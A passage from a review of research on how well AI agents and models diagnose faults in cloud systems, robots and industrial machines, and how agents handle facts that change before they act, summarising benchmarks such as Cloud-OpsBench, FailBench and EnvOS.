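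Each metastable problem combines a bad application setting with a resource limit, such as a cap on processor time. The setting shows up in traces and configuration files, and the agents usually found it. Like a quiet fault, the limit produces no errors of its own, and an agent can find it only by inspecting the configuration. No agent identified both in any run. Codex found the limit once but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. In RoboDx, Claude Opus 5.5 also often named only one of two faults.

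The agent made a different kind of mistake in one run, where a bad setting made programs pause too often to clear unused memory. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and another service, whose own work took only microseconds. It concluded that someone had added a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction to the network connection. No such delay existed, and the agent never checked the memory setting. The pauses could also produce the gap, so the gap alone was not enough to identify the cause. Researchers often inject artificial network delays in tests, so the agent may have been guessing what a benchmark would contain.

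### Newer models on other tests

The models in these runs date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Other benchmarks suggest that diagnosis remained difficult later in the year. Every frontier model scored below 50 per cent on similar Kubernetes problems in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) when it launched in May. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* contains 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 microservices. The best models named the true cause in 25 per cent of the incidents, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40 per cent. Traversal sells diagnostic agents, so it has an interest in showing that general models fall short.

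Scores also depend heavily on what information a model receives. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, used OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded failures from a telecoms system, a bank and an online market. They gave each model one fixed summary of every incident and no tools. Claude Opus 5 answered 10.5 per cent of the cases fully correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10.6 per cent. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, let Codex search the recordings freely with the older GPT-5.5, and it reached 44.9 per cent on a different selection of cases. (RCA stands for root cause analysis.)

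### What local knowledge is worth

The summaries in the first of these tests were poor evidence because they did not show how the systems normally behave. For example, the bank's Java programs fill up memory and clear it about every five minutes. The software that wrote the summaries compared each measurement with the few minutes before the incident, too short a time to cover the whole cycle, so it flagged one program's memory use as abnormal in 97 per cent of periods with no fault. When Lee and colleagues calculated the normal range from the entire fault-free period, the figure fell to 4 per cent.

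False alarms of this kind obscured the real evidence. The faulty component was among the suspects in 99 per cent of the bank's incidents, but it had the largest anomaly in only 8 per cent. An engineer who had worked at the bank for a month would know to ignore the memory cycle, but the summary given to the model doesn't include that information.

Agents that can search the recordings make similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that investigated slow responses in the telecoms system. It blamed one server's network-error counter because that counter had jumped the most, but the counter is always erratic under load. The true cause was a program with an overloaded processor. The processor reading had risen less, but its normal level was close to zero.

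In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps when an agent moves to another deployment. They used the online market in OpenRCA, which has two separate deployments. For each failure, the agent received the unusual readings from a 30-minute period. It had to name one or more of the component, the fault type and the start time (to within a minute), and it earned a full score only if every requested part was correct.

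The researchers first ran the agent on 70 failures from one deployment. They then gave a language model the correct answers and had it work backwards through the telemetry and report the evidence for each. The model used these reports to write rules for recognising each type of fault, and every rule had to cite a specific piece of evidence. Finally, the agent used the rules to diagnose 78 failures in the other deployment.

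| Rules given to the agent | Fully correct, out of 78 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 14.10 |
| Written from fault names and a list of measurements (control) | 15 | 19.23 |
| Written by hand | 19 | 24.36 |
| Mined from the first deployment | 28 | 35.90 |

*Results on the second deployment, from Gopal and Krishnan. All the agents used GPT-5.2.*

The control tests whether any sensible-looking rules would help as much as the mined rules. The same model wrote the control rules without seeing any failure data, so they contain only what it could infer from the names. Of the 180 measurements the control rules cited as evidence for a fault, 53 never become abnormal in this system, compared with 1 of 168 for the mined rules. For 7 of the 15 types of fault, the control's main warning sign was a measurement that never becomes abnormal. The model had predicted the wrong signatures, as the models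 in RoboDx did, and records of real failures corrected them.

The improvement from 11 to 28 cases is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the mined rules and the control is less certain (p = 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons), but is clear when partly correct answers also count. The researchers ran most versions of the agent only once. When they repeated the version with no rules, it solved 12 cases instead of 11.

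A rule of thumb can also fail because of local conditions. The agent's instructions were to prefer the component that became abnormal first, since causes come before effects. Deleting that instruction raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 19 and cut the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that a recording often begins while the system is still recovering from a previous, unrelated fault, so the earliest anomaly is left over from that fault. They did not test this explanation, and the change in correct answers comes from a single run.

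However, the two deployments share a layout and a list of possible faults, and differ only in the copies of each component. The experiment therefore shows that local knowledge carries over to a near-identical system, but it didn't test whether the rules still work after a company replaces its database or changes which services call each other.

Past incidents can mislead a model when the new fault is in a different component. Lee and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a worked example of an earlier incident along with each new incident. Without an example, the model named the right component first in 16 per cent of attempts. When the example had the same faulty component, accuracy rose to 56 per cent, but only to 21 per cent if the researchers hid the component names. When the example had a different faulty component, accuracy fell to 9 per cent, and the model repeated the name from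 the example in 44 per cent of attempts. Larger models may copy less, but agents that start from the last similar investigation, as the Kiro team's does, face the same risk.

### Correct answers without the evidence

An agent that matches symptoms to their usual causes can score well without confirming its answers. *Cloud-OpsBench* measures how often this happens. Its current version has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two applications, an online shop and a railway-ticket service. The agents investigate recorded snapshots of each failure, so they all see the same evidence, but the snapshots don't change as a live system would.

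For every case, the researchers listed the facts an investigator would need to establish to trace the failure from symptom to cause, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. Suppose a shop's payments fail because a setting directs traffic to the wrong place. An agent might need to find which service the payments depend on, see that no traffic reaches it, and compare the setting with the service's label. An agent that names the setting after the first step would be right, but it would not have ruled out a crashed service.

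The best of the eleven models tested named both the component and the type of fault in 78 per cent of shop cases and 68 per cent of ticket-service cases. The eleven models averaged 59 and 49 per cent. GPT-5 gave a correct answer with incomplete evidence in 33.1 per cent of shop cases and 29.4 per cent of ticket-service cases. Even if GPT-5 had the best score in both systems, at least two in five of its correct answers lacked full evidence.

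Some of these answers may still have been reasonable, since an engineer who spots an obviously wrong setting might not trace every step back to the customer's complaint. But an unconfirmed answer depends on the usual link between symptom and cause, which a deployment shift can break. The agents also chose from a list of possible components and fault types, which makes a lucky guess easier than in practice.

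More computation did not reliably fix the problem. Different agent programs using the same model had similar accuracy, but the completeness of their evidence and their cost varied widely. Letting agents reuse experience from earlier cases sometimes helped, but the benefit varied by model, application and method.

### Agents that try to keep up with the system

Cloud systems change constantly. Kubernetes adds copies of a service when traffic rises, removes them when it falls, and moves them between servers. Engineers release new versions that call different services. An agent's fixed map of which components depend on which will gradually become outdated.

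*TopoEvo* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the system's servers, services and running copies. The links show which components call which, and where each one runs. A neural network uses the graph and the telemetry to rank the likely causes. The program also converts each component's state into one of 128 standard symptoms, such as "overloaded" or "timing out", so a language model can work with short descriptions instead of long columns of numbers.

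Several language-model agents then check the ranking. One proposes explanations in which a fault spreads along links in the graph. At least one explanation must name as the cause a component that was probably only affected by the fault, so that a later check can rule it out. Other agents collect evidence from metrics, logs and traces. A final agent checks whether the suspected cause became abnormal before its supposed effects and whether a path connects them. These checks are meant to catch cases where the neural network ranks an affected component above the cause. In one example, an overloaded payment service slowed a user-account service, which in turn caused timeouts at the site's entry point, but the network ranked the user-account service first and the payment service second.

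TopoEvo adapts in two ways. It stores solved incidents and replaces its records about individual running copies of a service faster than those about services and servers, because the copies change most often. It also retrains its neural network on its most confident diagnoses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. This retraining is risky after a deployment shift, because a confident mistake would become a training example.

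Across four sets of test cases, TopoEvo ranked the correct component first in 66 to 84 per cent of cases. It beat the best competing method on three sets, by at most 3.4 percentage points, and fell slightly behind on the fourth. Removing the adaptive part lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points on two of the sets. The paper's text and table give different accuracies for the full system on the one set from a real company (71.9 and 75.66 per cent). That discrepancy is bigger than TopoEvo's largest lead, which was on the same set, so small differences deserve little weight.

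These tests include only limited change. In the main public dataset, Kubernetes moves the copies of ten services among six servers, but the services stay the same. No experiment trains the system on one layout and tests it on another. The loss from removing the adaptive part may therefore reflect the value of remembering past incidents in a stable system.

OpsHarness, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the diagnosis to a general agent such as Codex or Claude Code and gives it a growing store of notes about the system. A set-up step samples the telemetry and writes a description of the components and measurements. After each incident, an engineer tells OpsHarness whether the diagnosis was right and gives the actual cause. OpsHarness then compares successful and failed investigations and proposes new rules, for example that a certain counter fluctuates with load and is not evidence by itself.

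Each proposal must improve accuracy or reduce cost on the cases it came from, without making results worse on a separate set of past cases. About 37 per cent of proposals fail this test.

The program learned from the earliest 80 per cent of cases in each dataset and was tested on the rest. Averaged over four models, the general agents alone were fully correct in 36.1 per cent of cases. With OpsHarness they reached 41.4 per cent without learning and 59.0 per cent with it. Splitting the cases by time is a fairer test than splitting them randomly, because the program never learns from incidents that happened after the ones it is tested on. But the training and test cases come from the same systems, so this mainly measures learning about a stable system.

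A dataset from a large cloud company comes closer to real change because it contains 88 failures that occurred while engineers were changing the system. OpsHarness raised average accuracy on this dataset from 24 to 74 per cent. However, the test set had only about 18 failures if the researchers divided them in the same way as the others. The result also does not show whether rules from before a change became misleading afterwards. Testing that would require comparing the same rules before and after the change.

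Huang and colleagues argue that a major change would at worst return OpsHarness to its starting performance of 41.4 per cent, since engineers can rerun the set-up and the program deletes rules that later cases contradict. They did not measure this, and another of their experiments casts doubt on it. When they removed the two tests for new rules, accuracy at the end of a long series of cases was 33 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the version that never learned. With one model, a rule that gave more weight to network problems led the agent to misdiagnose processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly. Bad rules can therefore make diagnoses less accurate than they would be with no learned rules, and a change to the system could make good rules misleading until enough new incidents contradict them.

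Most of the mistakes that remained after learning occurred when the program first encountered a type of fault. It had no earlier case to draw on and improved only after an engineer supplied the answer.

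## How accurate are diagnoses of robots and machines from images and sensors?

Cloud agents work mostly from text, but a robot may log nothing when it drops a cup. The evidence is then in camera images, joint positions and forces, and a model has to work out from these whether the attempt failed and why. Most tests of vision-language models on robots cover only failure detection.

### How researchers create failures for training

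Robot datasets contain few failures because researchers mostly record successful demonstrations, and letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be dangerous. Researchers therefore create failures by disturbing successful demonstrations. Most of these demonstrations show a single arm working at a table.

REFLECT (2023) turned a robot's recordings, including non-visual ones, into written summaries and used a language model to look for the failure in them. AHA (2024) disturbed demonstrations in a simulator and trained a vision-language model to explain what had gone wrong. RoboFAC (2025) added questions about the type of failure, where it occurred and how to correct it.

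In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a general vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, to judge a robot's plans and completed steps, and called the result Guardian. They created failures from both simulated and real demonstrations. In the simulator, they reran a demonstration with one step changed, so that the gripper stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong object or left the right one in the wrong place. They could not change the motion in a real recording, so they changed the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a spoon in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to put the spoon beside the pot. They also introduced errors into written plans by deleting, swapping or altering steps. These methods produced more than 36,000 training examples.

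In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on mismatched instructions. They made the mismatch harder to spot by choosing instructions of the same kind as the original, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one.

In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm doing three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. They shifted, rotated or froze the arm at one stage of each demonstration. They then calculated a movement to bring the arm back on course, and kept the example only if the task succeeded with that movement added.

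### Scores on unseen tasks, scenes and robots

Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real-world recordings that it had not trained on. It correctly judged whether a step had succeeded 86 per cent of the time on RoboFail, 77 per cent on UR5-Fail and 85 per cent on RoboVQA. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which did not have Guardian's training, scored 80, 77 and 79 per cent. Guardian judged plans correctly 70 per cent of the time on RoboFail, which has only 30 plans, and 89 per cent on UR5-Fail. The UR5-Fail plan result is weaker evidence of accuracy in new conditions, because the team created the faulty plans with the same method as the training plans.

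The team also tested Guardian on a real arm, where it checked each plan and step, and the robot could try again up to three times. In half of the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. The robot completed 38 of 60 disturbed trials with Guardian and 9 of 60 with no checker. Part of the gain came from trying again, since the robot completed 25 with InternVL3-8B without the failure training. But this checker lowered successes in undisturbed trials from 34 to 28 out of 60, while Guardian raised them to 44.

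I-FailSense was about 90 per cent accurate at detecting failures in the simulator it trained on. In another simulator, it detected 89 per cent of 400 failures, most of them errors of movement. That test included no successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100 per cent. On 276 recordings of real robots, I-FailSense was right 56 per cent of the time with one camera view and 62 per cent with two. Retraining part of it on real recordings raised these figures to 71 and 74 per cent, but Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, scored 69 and 75 per cent without any training on failures.

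Of the three systems, only FailSafe was scored on identifying the type of fault. Lin and colleagues used 1,712 examples with objects in new positions. FailSafe correctly judged whether there was a failure in 91 per cent of them and gave the correct type and direction of the fault in 84 per cent. GPT-4o scored 70 and 20 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62 and 14 per cent. A program that always answered "failure" would have detected failures more accurately than both GPT-4o and Gemini, because about 76 per cent of the examples were failures.

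FailSafe can also take over briefly to correct a robot during a task. This raised the average success rate from 53 to 71 per cent with unfamiliar objects, and from 85 to 92 per cent with an unfamiliar robot arm. These trials all took place in the simulator, and they did not measure how often FailSafe identified the right fault.

### The same detectors on other people's recordings

A detector trained on artificial failures may learn to recognise the method that produced them. For example, if researchers create failures by repeating the first image at the end, a detector can score well by checking whether the first and last images match. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested for this using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and several of the sources were unrelated to failure-detection research.

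Thirteen models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Each was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent, whatever the proportion of failures.

The best model, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77 per cent. All five models specially trained on robot failures scored lower than the general models they were based on, although the difference was negligible for two of them.

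| Detector | After failure training | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| RoboReward | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| ViFailback | 58.7 | 67.5 |
| RoboFAC | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| I-FailSense | 50.3 | 50.6 |

*Mean balanced accuracy in per cent, from Navasardyan and colleagues. FailSafe was not among the models.*

The Guardian result is consistent with the earlier one. On the two sources from Guardian's own developers, Navasardyan and colleagues got nearly the same scores as the developers had published. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 59.6 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the model it was trained from. The training therefore improved results on familiar kinds of recording but worsened them on others.

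RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6 per cent can be explained by its tendency to label almost everything a failure, because failures made up 79.7 per cent of its original test. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes.

The models did best when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, and worst when the outcome depended on physical contact. On a set of assembly tasks, such as fitting parts into a board, no model scored above 60 per cent. A peg that stops just short of its hole covers only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole table. Cropping the picture to the important area raised Gemini's average from 77.3 to 79.7 per cent, but its score on the assembly tasks reached only 59 per cent.

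Models also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one attempt, the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B, the best openly available model in the test, received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. Its reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so more reasoning did not prevent such mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, so they can't say how common each kind is, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

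Some of the sources include force or sound recordings, but the benchmark uses only images. A force sensor might easily detect a peg that isn't fully in its hole.

### Which hand was late?

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) measured what each sensor can reveal about the cause of a failure. They simulated two robot arms opening a locked door. One arm puts a square key in the lock and turns it, while the other pushes the door. The key springs back when released. The door opens only if it is pushed hard enough while the key is turned. The force needed is between 20 and 700 newtons, changes with every attempt, and does not appear in any sensor reading.

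A script controlled both arms and injected at most one fault per attempt. The researchers then used the simulator's own record of the lock, key and push to determine why each attempt had failed, so the labels did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a video. The 758 attempts, on 17 doors, comprised:

- 174 successes
- 198 attempts with a wrong movement, including 106 in which the key slipped out of the lock while still in the robot's grip
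- 133 in which the push was strong enough but one hand was late
- 134 in which the hands acted together but the push was too weak
- 119 in which one hand was late and the push was also too weak

For each sensor, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two causes apart and tested it on doors not used in training. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random attempt with one cause above a random attempt on the same door with the other cause. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

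| Source of information | Key slipped | Key hand late | Pushing hand late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist torque, key hand | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.753 |
| Contact between key and lock | 0.986 | 0.949 | 0.646 |
| Wrist force, pushing hand | 0.519 | 0.398 | 0.966 |
| Contact between hand and door | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.968 |
| Positions and speeds of both arms | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Images from three cameras | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.968 |

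*How well each source separates the named cause from a push that was merely too weak, from Bonin and colleagues.*

Sensors on the hand holding the key detected when the key slipped, while sensors on the hand that pushed did no better than chance. Each hand's sensors were also far better at detecting a delay in that hand than in the other. Reliably detecting a delay in either arm required information about both. The arms' positions and speeds, 108 numbers per attempt, worked as well as three cameras, so expensive sensors were unnecessary.

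A robot with force sensing only in its pushing hand would therefore mistake a late key turn for a weak push, because the hand meets the same resistance in both cases. It would conclude that it should push harder, even though the key has not yet turned.

### A cause that no sensor can reveal

Even with all of these sensors, a robot can't tell whether a late key hand was the only reason an attempt failed. Suppose the robot pushes with 200 newtons before the key turns. If the lock needs 150 newtons, the late hand was the only problem, but if it needs 300, the push was also too weak. In both cases, the door stays shut and the sensors record the same thing.

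Better analysis of the recordings would not help. On any given door, the pushing hand delivers the same force in every attempt where the key hand is late. These attempts differ only in the hidden threshold, which affects nothing the robot can sense until the key turns. Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible score is therefore exactly 0.5. Their classifiers scored at most 0.554, but reached 1.000 when given the state of the latch, which depends on the threshold.

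When the pushing hand was late, the calculated limit was 0.509. Two sources of information scored higher, at 0.731 and 0.616, but the researchers tried 24 combinations, and scores this high could easily have occurred by chance.

These limits apply to *passive* sensing, in which the robot only studies what it has already recorded. It could learn more by correcting the timing and pushing again with the same force. If the door then opens, the first push was strong enough.

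### When the arms start at random times

The classifiers' success in identifying the late hand depended on the script's fixed schedule. If the key always turns at a set time, an arm still carrying it towards the lock at that time must be late. In a second set of 400 attempts, the arms started at random times, so an arm's position at a given moment no longer showed whether it was late. Classifiers using arm positions, commands or images now all scored at most 0.65. Scores from arm positions, previously the best source, fell to 0.509 for the key hand and 0.498 for the pushing hand.

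The difference between the two arms' start times still identified the late hand almost perfectly (1.000 and 0.990), but the classifiers did not work out that difference from the recordings. A real robot's delays follow no fixed schedule, so the high scores in the table would probably not carry over to real robots without a program that compares the two arms' timing directly.

### What the model encodes and what it answers

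The researchers also tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B. They showed it two images from the front camera and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late, wording the question three ways for each hand. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

With the same images, the model could look excellent or useless at diagnosis depending on the wording. Scores for a late key hand ranged from 0.468 to 0.976, with a median of 0.497. Scores for a late pushing hand ranged from 0.368 to 0.973, with a median of 0.604.

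A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before producing an answer, identified the late hand with scores of 0.987 and 0.984. The model had therefore extracted the necessary information from the images but did not reliably use it to answer. The answer depends on one particular combination of the internal numbers, which was no more similar to the classifier's combination than two random combinations would be to each other.

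Showing the model a successful attempt on the same door beforehand raised its median scores to 0.971 for the key hand and 0.793 for the pushing hand, so a reference example may be a practical way to improve its answers. But these tests used the fixed schedule, so both the answers and the internal state may depend on the same timing cues that failed when the arms started at random times.

### Repairing one cause or both

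To find out how much the diagnosis matters for repair, Bonin and colleagues replayed the 386 attempts in which a hand was late, the push was too weak, or both. They could remove the delay, push harder, or do both, while keeping everything else the same.

When a late hand was the only cause of failure, removing the delay opened the door in 127 of 133 attempts. When a weak push was the only cause, pushing harder opened it in 81 of 134. When both causes were present, removing the delay alone worked in 3 of 119 attempts, pushing harder alone worked in none, and doing both worked in 81.

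The researchers then compared four ways of choosing a repair, each allowed at most two tries. The first names a single cause, corrects it, and tries the other correction alone if the door stays shut. The second, *escalation*, checks only whether the two hands acted at the same time. If they did, it pushes harder; if not, it removes the delay. If the door still doesn't open, it applies both corrections together. The third bases the repair on the true cause, and the fourth always applies both corrections.

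| Method | Repaired on first try | Repaired within two tries | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Escalate to both corrections | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Know the true cause | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Always apply both corrections | 297 | 297 | 386 |

*Out of 386 failed attempts, from Bonin and colleagues.*

Escalation repaired 86 more attempts than naming a single cause did, and as many as when the true causes were known. Of those 86 attempts, 78 had two causes. Escalation works because the robot doesn't have to decide something it can't determine from its sensors. This is also relevant to RoboDx, where models often named only one of two faults. An agent that can't rule out a second fault may do better to plan for both than to pick the more likely one.

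The last row complicates the case for diagnosis, because applying both corrections without any diagnosis repaired 297 attempts on the first try. In this experiment, diagnosis helped by avoiding pushing harder than necessary, which escalation did in 63 attempts. That matters if a hard push can damage something or hurt someone. Diagnosis would matter more on a machine with dozens of possible repairs, where applying them all would be impractical. The replays also reproduced each attempt exactly, whereas a failed first try on a real door might bend the key or move the robot.

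### Industrial machines and changing operating conditions

Industrial machines usually have sensors for quantities such as vibration, temperature and pressure. These readings depend on operating conditions as well as faults. For example, a healthy bearing can vibrate differently under a heavier load. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), which proposes a diagnostic agent for such machines, explains that a model trained under one condition may need retraining and new tests under another. This requires labelled examples of faults in the new condition, which are hard to get.

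Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Two-Stage Transformer Framework for Cross-Domain Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, tested a model under changed conditions. It averaged 92.61 per cent accuracy across four real-world bearing datasets, after learning from other datasets and from labels for 10 per cent of the new data, so the new setting was not entirely unseen. The model is a small network trained on vibration signals, not a chatbot that reasons about a fault, though its design is like that of GPT-2, an early language model.

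General language models have had more trouble with numerical readings. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano hourly readings from nine sensors in a simulated heating and cooling system. The models detected faults better from summary statistics, such as averages and trends, than from raw readings. GPT-4.1-nano's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.84 with statistics and as low as 0.79 with raw readings. A simple set of rules scored 0.85.

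None of these scores shows much skill. Judging by their other results, the rules raised an alarm in almost every hour, and the best version of the language model did nearly the same. Since faults were present about 73 per cent of the time, a constant alarm was enough for a high score. Naming the fault was harder, and GPT-4o reached an F1 score of only 0.59, even though there were three possible faults and its instructions described the signature of each.

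The study also tested whether correcting the models helped. A filter became blocked repeatedly over 20 simulated days, and the model received the right answers after each round. Most versions got worse and kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period. One version of GPT-4o learned to report that there was no fault, but then missed the next blockage. These are older models, and the study did not test them on an unfamiliar operating condition.

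### Adding a specialised tool

A language model may be more useful if a specialised program analyses the readings first. Kim (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* with seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The main test used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, with six possible diagnoses. The models received a numerical summary of each run and definitions of the faults. The specialised program was a conventional statistical classifier.

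The language models were right 64.67 per cent of the time on average by themselves, and 77.43 per cent of the time when given the tool's diagnosis. The tool alone was right 83.33 per cent of the time, so letting a language model make the final diagnosis reduced accuracy. The size of the reduction is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 12 percentage points.

The models would have been right 92.76 per cent of the time, much more often than they were, if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the tool's. They mostly erred by not accepting the tool's correct answers. In the 295 cases where only the tool was right, the model failed to correct its answer 140 times. In the 99 cases where only the model was right, it adopted the tool's mistake 15 times.

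The prompt may have contributed to the loss, since it described the tool's diagnosis as prior information and not as physical evidence. But the loss remained when Kim told the models to weigh the two sources against each other. Kim also chose a tool that made enough mistakes so that the models would have something to correct. The runs were new to the tool, but they came from the same simulated plant with the same kinds of fault, so the study did not test unfamiliar operating conditions.

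### Machine tools and nuclear plants

Other systems give the language model a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked facts. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for computer-controlled machine tools. It links 1,549 items, including symptoms, alarm codes, causes and solutions, drawn from fault cases, repair records and other company data. When a user reports an alarm, the program finds the relevant part of the graph, and a language model uses it to suggest causes and ask follow-up questions.

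Liu and colleagues asked experienced engineers to rate the system's answers to 41 fault scenarios. After the system had learned from feedback, it scored higher than an engineer with two years' experience. But the faults were all common ones, and the study did not separately test new operating conditions. If a user gives no feedback on an answer, the system also gives more weight to the path through the graph that led to it. After deployment conditions change, an outdated diagnosis could become more prominent because nobody complained about it.

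In work on nuclear plants, language models have mostly helped people use a diagnostic model rather than diagnosing faults from readings themselves. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) used GPT-4 to build a graph of a backup water-supply system's parts and functions from documents about it. An operator can ask what would happen if a certain pump failed, and GPT-4 chooses a program that traces the effects through the graph. The paper reports over 90 per cent accuracy in extracting key elements from the documents, which does not measure how often the system would identify a fault in a running plant, under familiar or new conditions.

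At Argonne National Laboratory in the US, a physics-based program called PRO-AID diagnoses faults and GPT-4 explains the diagnoses. According to NEI Magazine, PRO-AID uses equations for quantities such as heat and flow to check whether sensor readings agree with one another. Each fault violates a particular set of equations, which PRO-AID uses to identify it. In a demonstration on a loop of liquid sodium, operators added 10 °C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, PRO-AID detected the discrepancy, and the violated equations matched only a fault in that sensor. GPT-4 then explained to the operator why the other sensors were not faulty.

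This division of labour avoids the main weakness that RoboDx revealed, because the language model doesn't have to predict the signatures. Equations based on physics should also work better under new operating conditions than patterns learned from past faults. However, the demonstration didn't test this, and it injected only one fault, so it gives no accuracy rate. PRO-AID's equations contain values fitted to plant data, so engineers might have to refit them after replacing a pump or a heat exchanger.

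## What happens when a fact changes after the agent has read it?

An agent acts on what it last read. Before it acts, the model generates its reasoning, other tools run, and sometimes a person must approve the action. If a fact changes during this time, a repair based on a correct diagnosis can become harmful. For example, an agent reads that a service has run out of memory and proposes a restart. While the agent waits for approval, an engineer restarts the service and begins to restore lost data. If the agent's restart then goes ahead, it interrupts the restoration.

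### How likely a change is

The gap between reading a fact and acting on it usually lasts seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its action across ten ordinary desktop tasks. The robot planner in *HiMe* (2026) took a median of 6 to 7 seconds with models running on a local computer, and 39 seconds with a different model accessed through an online service. Waiting for a person's approval can add minutes or hours.

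If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance of at least one within t seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

This follows from dividing the delay into n short slices. The chance that a given slice contains a change is about rt/n, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the slices get shorter.

If one relevant change happens per minute on average, r is 1/60 per second. The chance of a change is then 18 per cent during a 12-second delay and 85 per cent during a 114-second delay. Halving the longer delay to 57 seconds lowers the chance only to 61 per cent. This rate is invented, but a plan that depends on many fairly stable facts could reach it. For example, ten facts that each change independently once every ten minutes on average would together produce an average of one change a minute.

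Real changes may also cluster. A server can run unchanged for days, then change a dozen times in ten minutes as engineers and automatic programs respond to an outage. A repair agent works mostly during outages, so a rate of change averaged over a month would understate its risk of acting on outdated facts.

### Testing whether an agent notices

The formula gives the chance that a fact changes, but an agent that rechecks the fact before acting may still get the right result. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do so in simulated office software.

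Such tests can easily go wrong. The change might happen before the agent reads the old value, so that nothing has become stale, or it might make the task impossible, so that every agent fails. EnvOS checks each test for these problems before any model runs. The application must first show the original value, and a later request from the agent must then trigger the change exactly once, which a log records. A script must complete the task after the change, to confirm that the task is still solvable, and deliberately careless scripts must fail, to confirm that the test can detect the mistake. The researchers also corrupt some records on purpose to check the grader.

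During each run, EnvOS separately records the page the application served and the image the model received, so that a delivery problem doesn't count as the agent's mistake. These precautions uncovered 11 defects during development, 7 of them in code that had already graded a model. But the system accepted as clean 12 of 39 corrupted records designed by another AI agent, although the researchers dispute some of that agent's labels.

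In the clinic task, an agent uses email, a calendar and a booking site to arrange an appointment. The site changes the appointment's location after the agent has seen it. In the insurance task, the agent approves a payment equal to the claim minus a deductible, up to the policy's current limit. With a claim of 900, a deductible of 100 and a limit of 1,000, the right payment is 800, but it drops to 600 if the limit falls to 600 before approval.

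| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

*Tasks completed correctly after a change, from Kadu and colleagues. The original record stayed available in every version.*

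In the clinic task, Opus followed the link in only 1 of the 16 runs with a reminder, but it nearly always used the new location when the site displayed it. Displaying the location also saved the agent from having to look for it, which may have helped because each run allowed only 48 actions.

Opus did much better on insurance, where it looked up the policy again in all ten runs without a reminder, possibly because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change. The clinic instructions contain no such hint. Sonnet received the same insurance instructions but looked up the policy again in only one of ten runs and used the old limit in the other nine.

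The clinic result for showing the new location rather than a reminder remained significant after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet's improvement on insurance was significant in its own planned test, but not after the same correction.

### Why these scores are not a general failure rate

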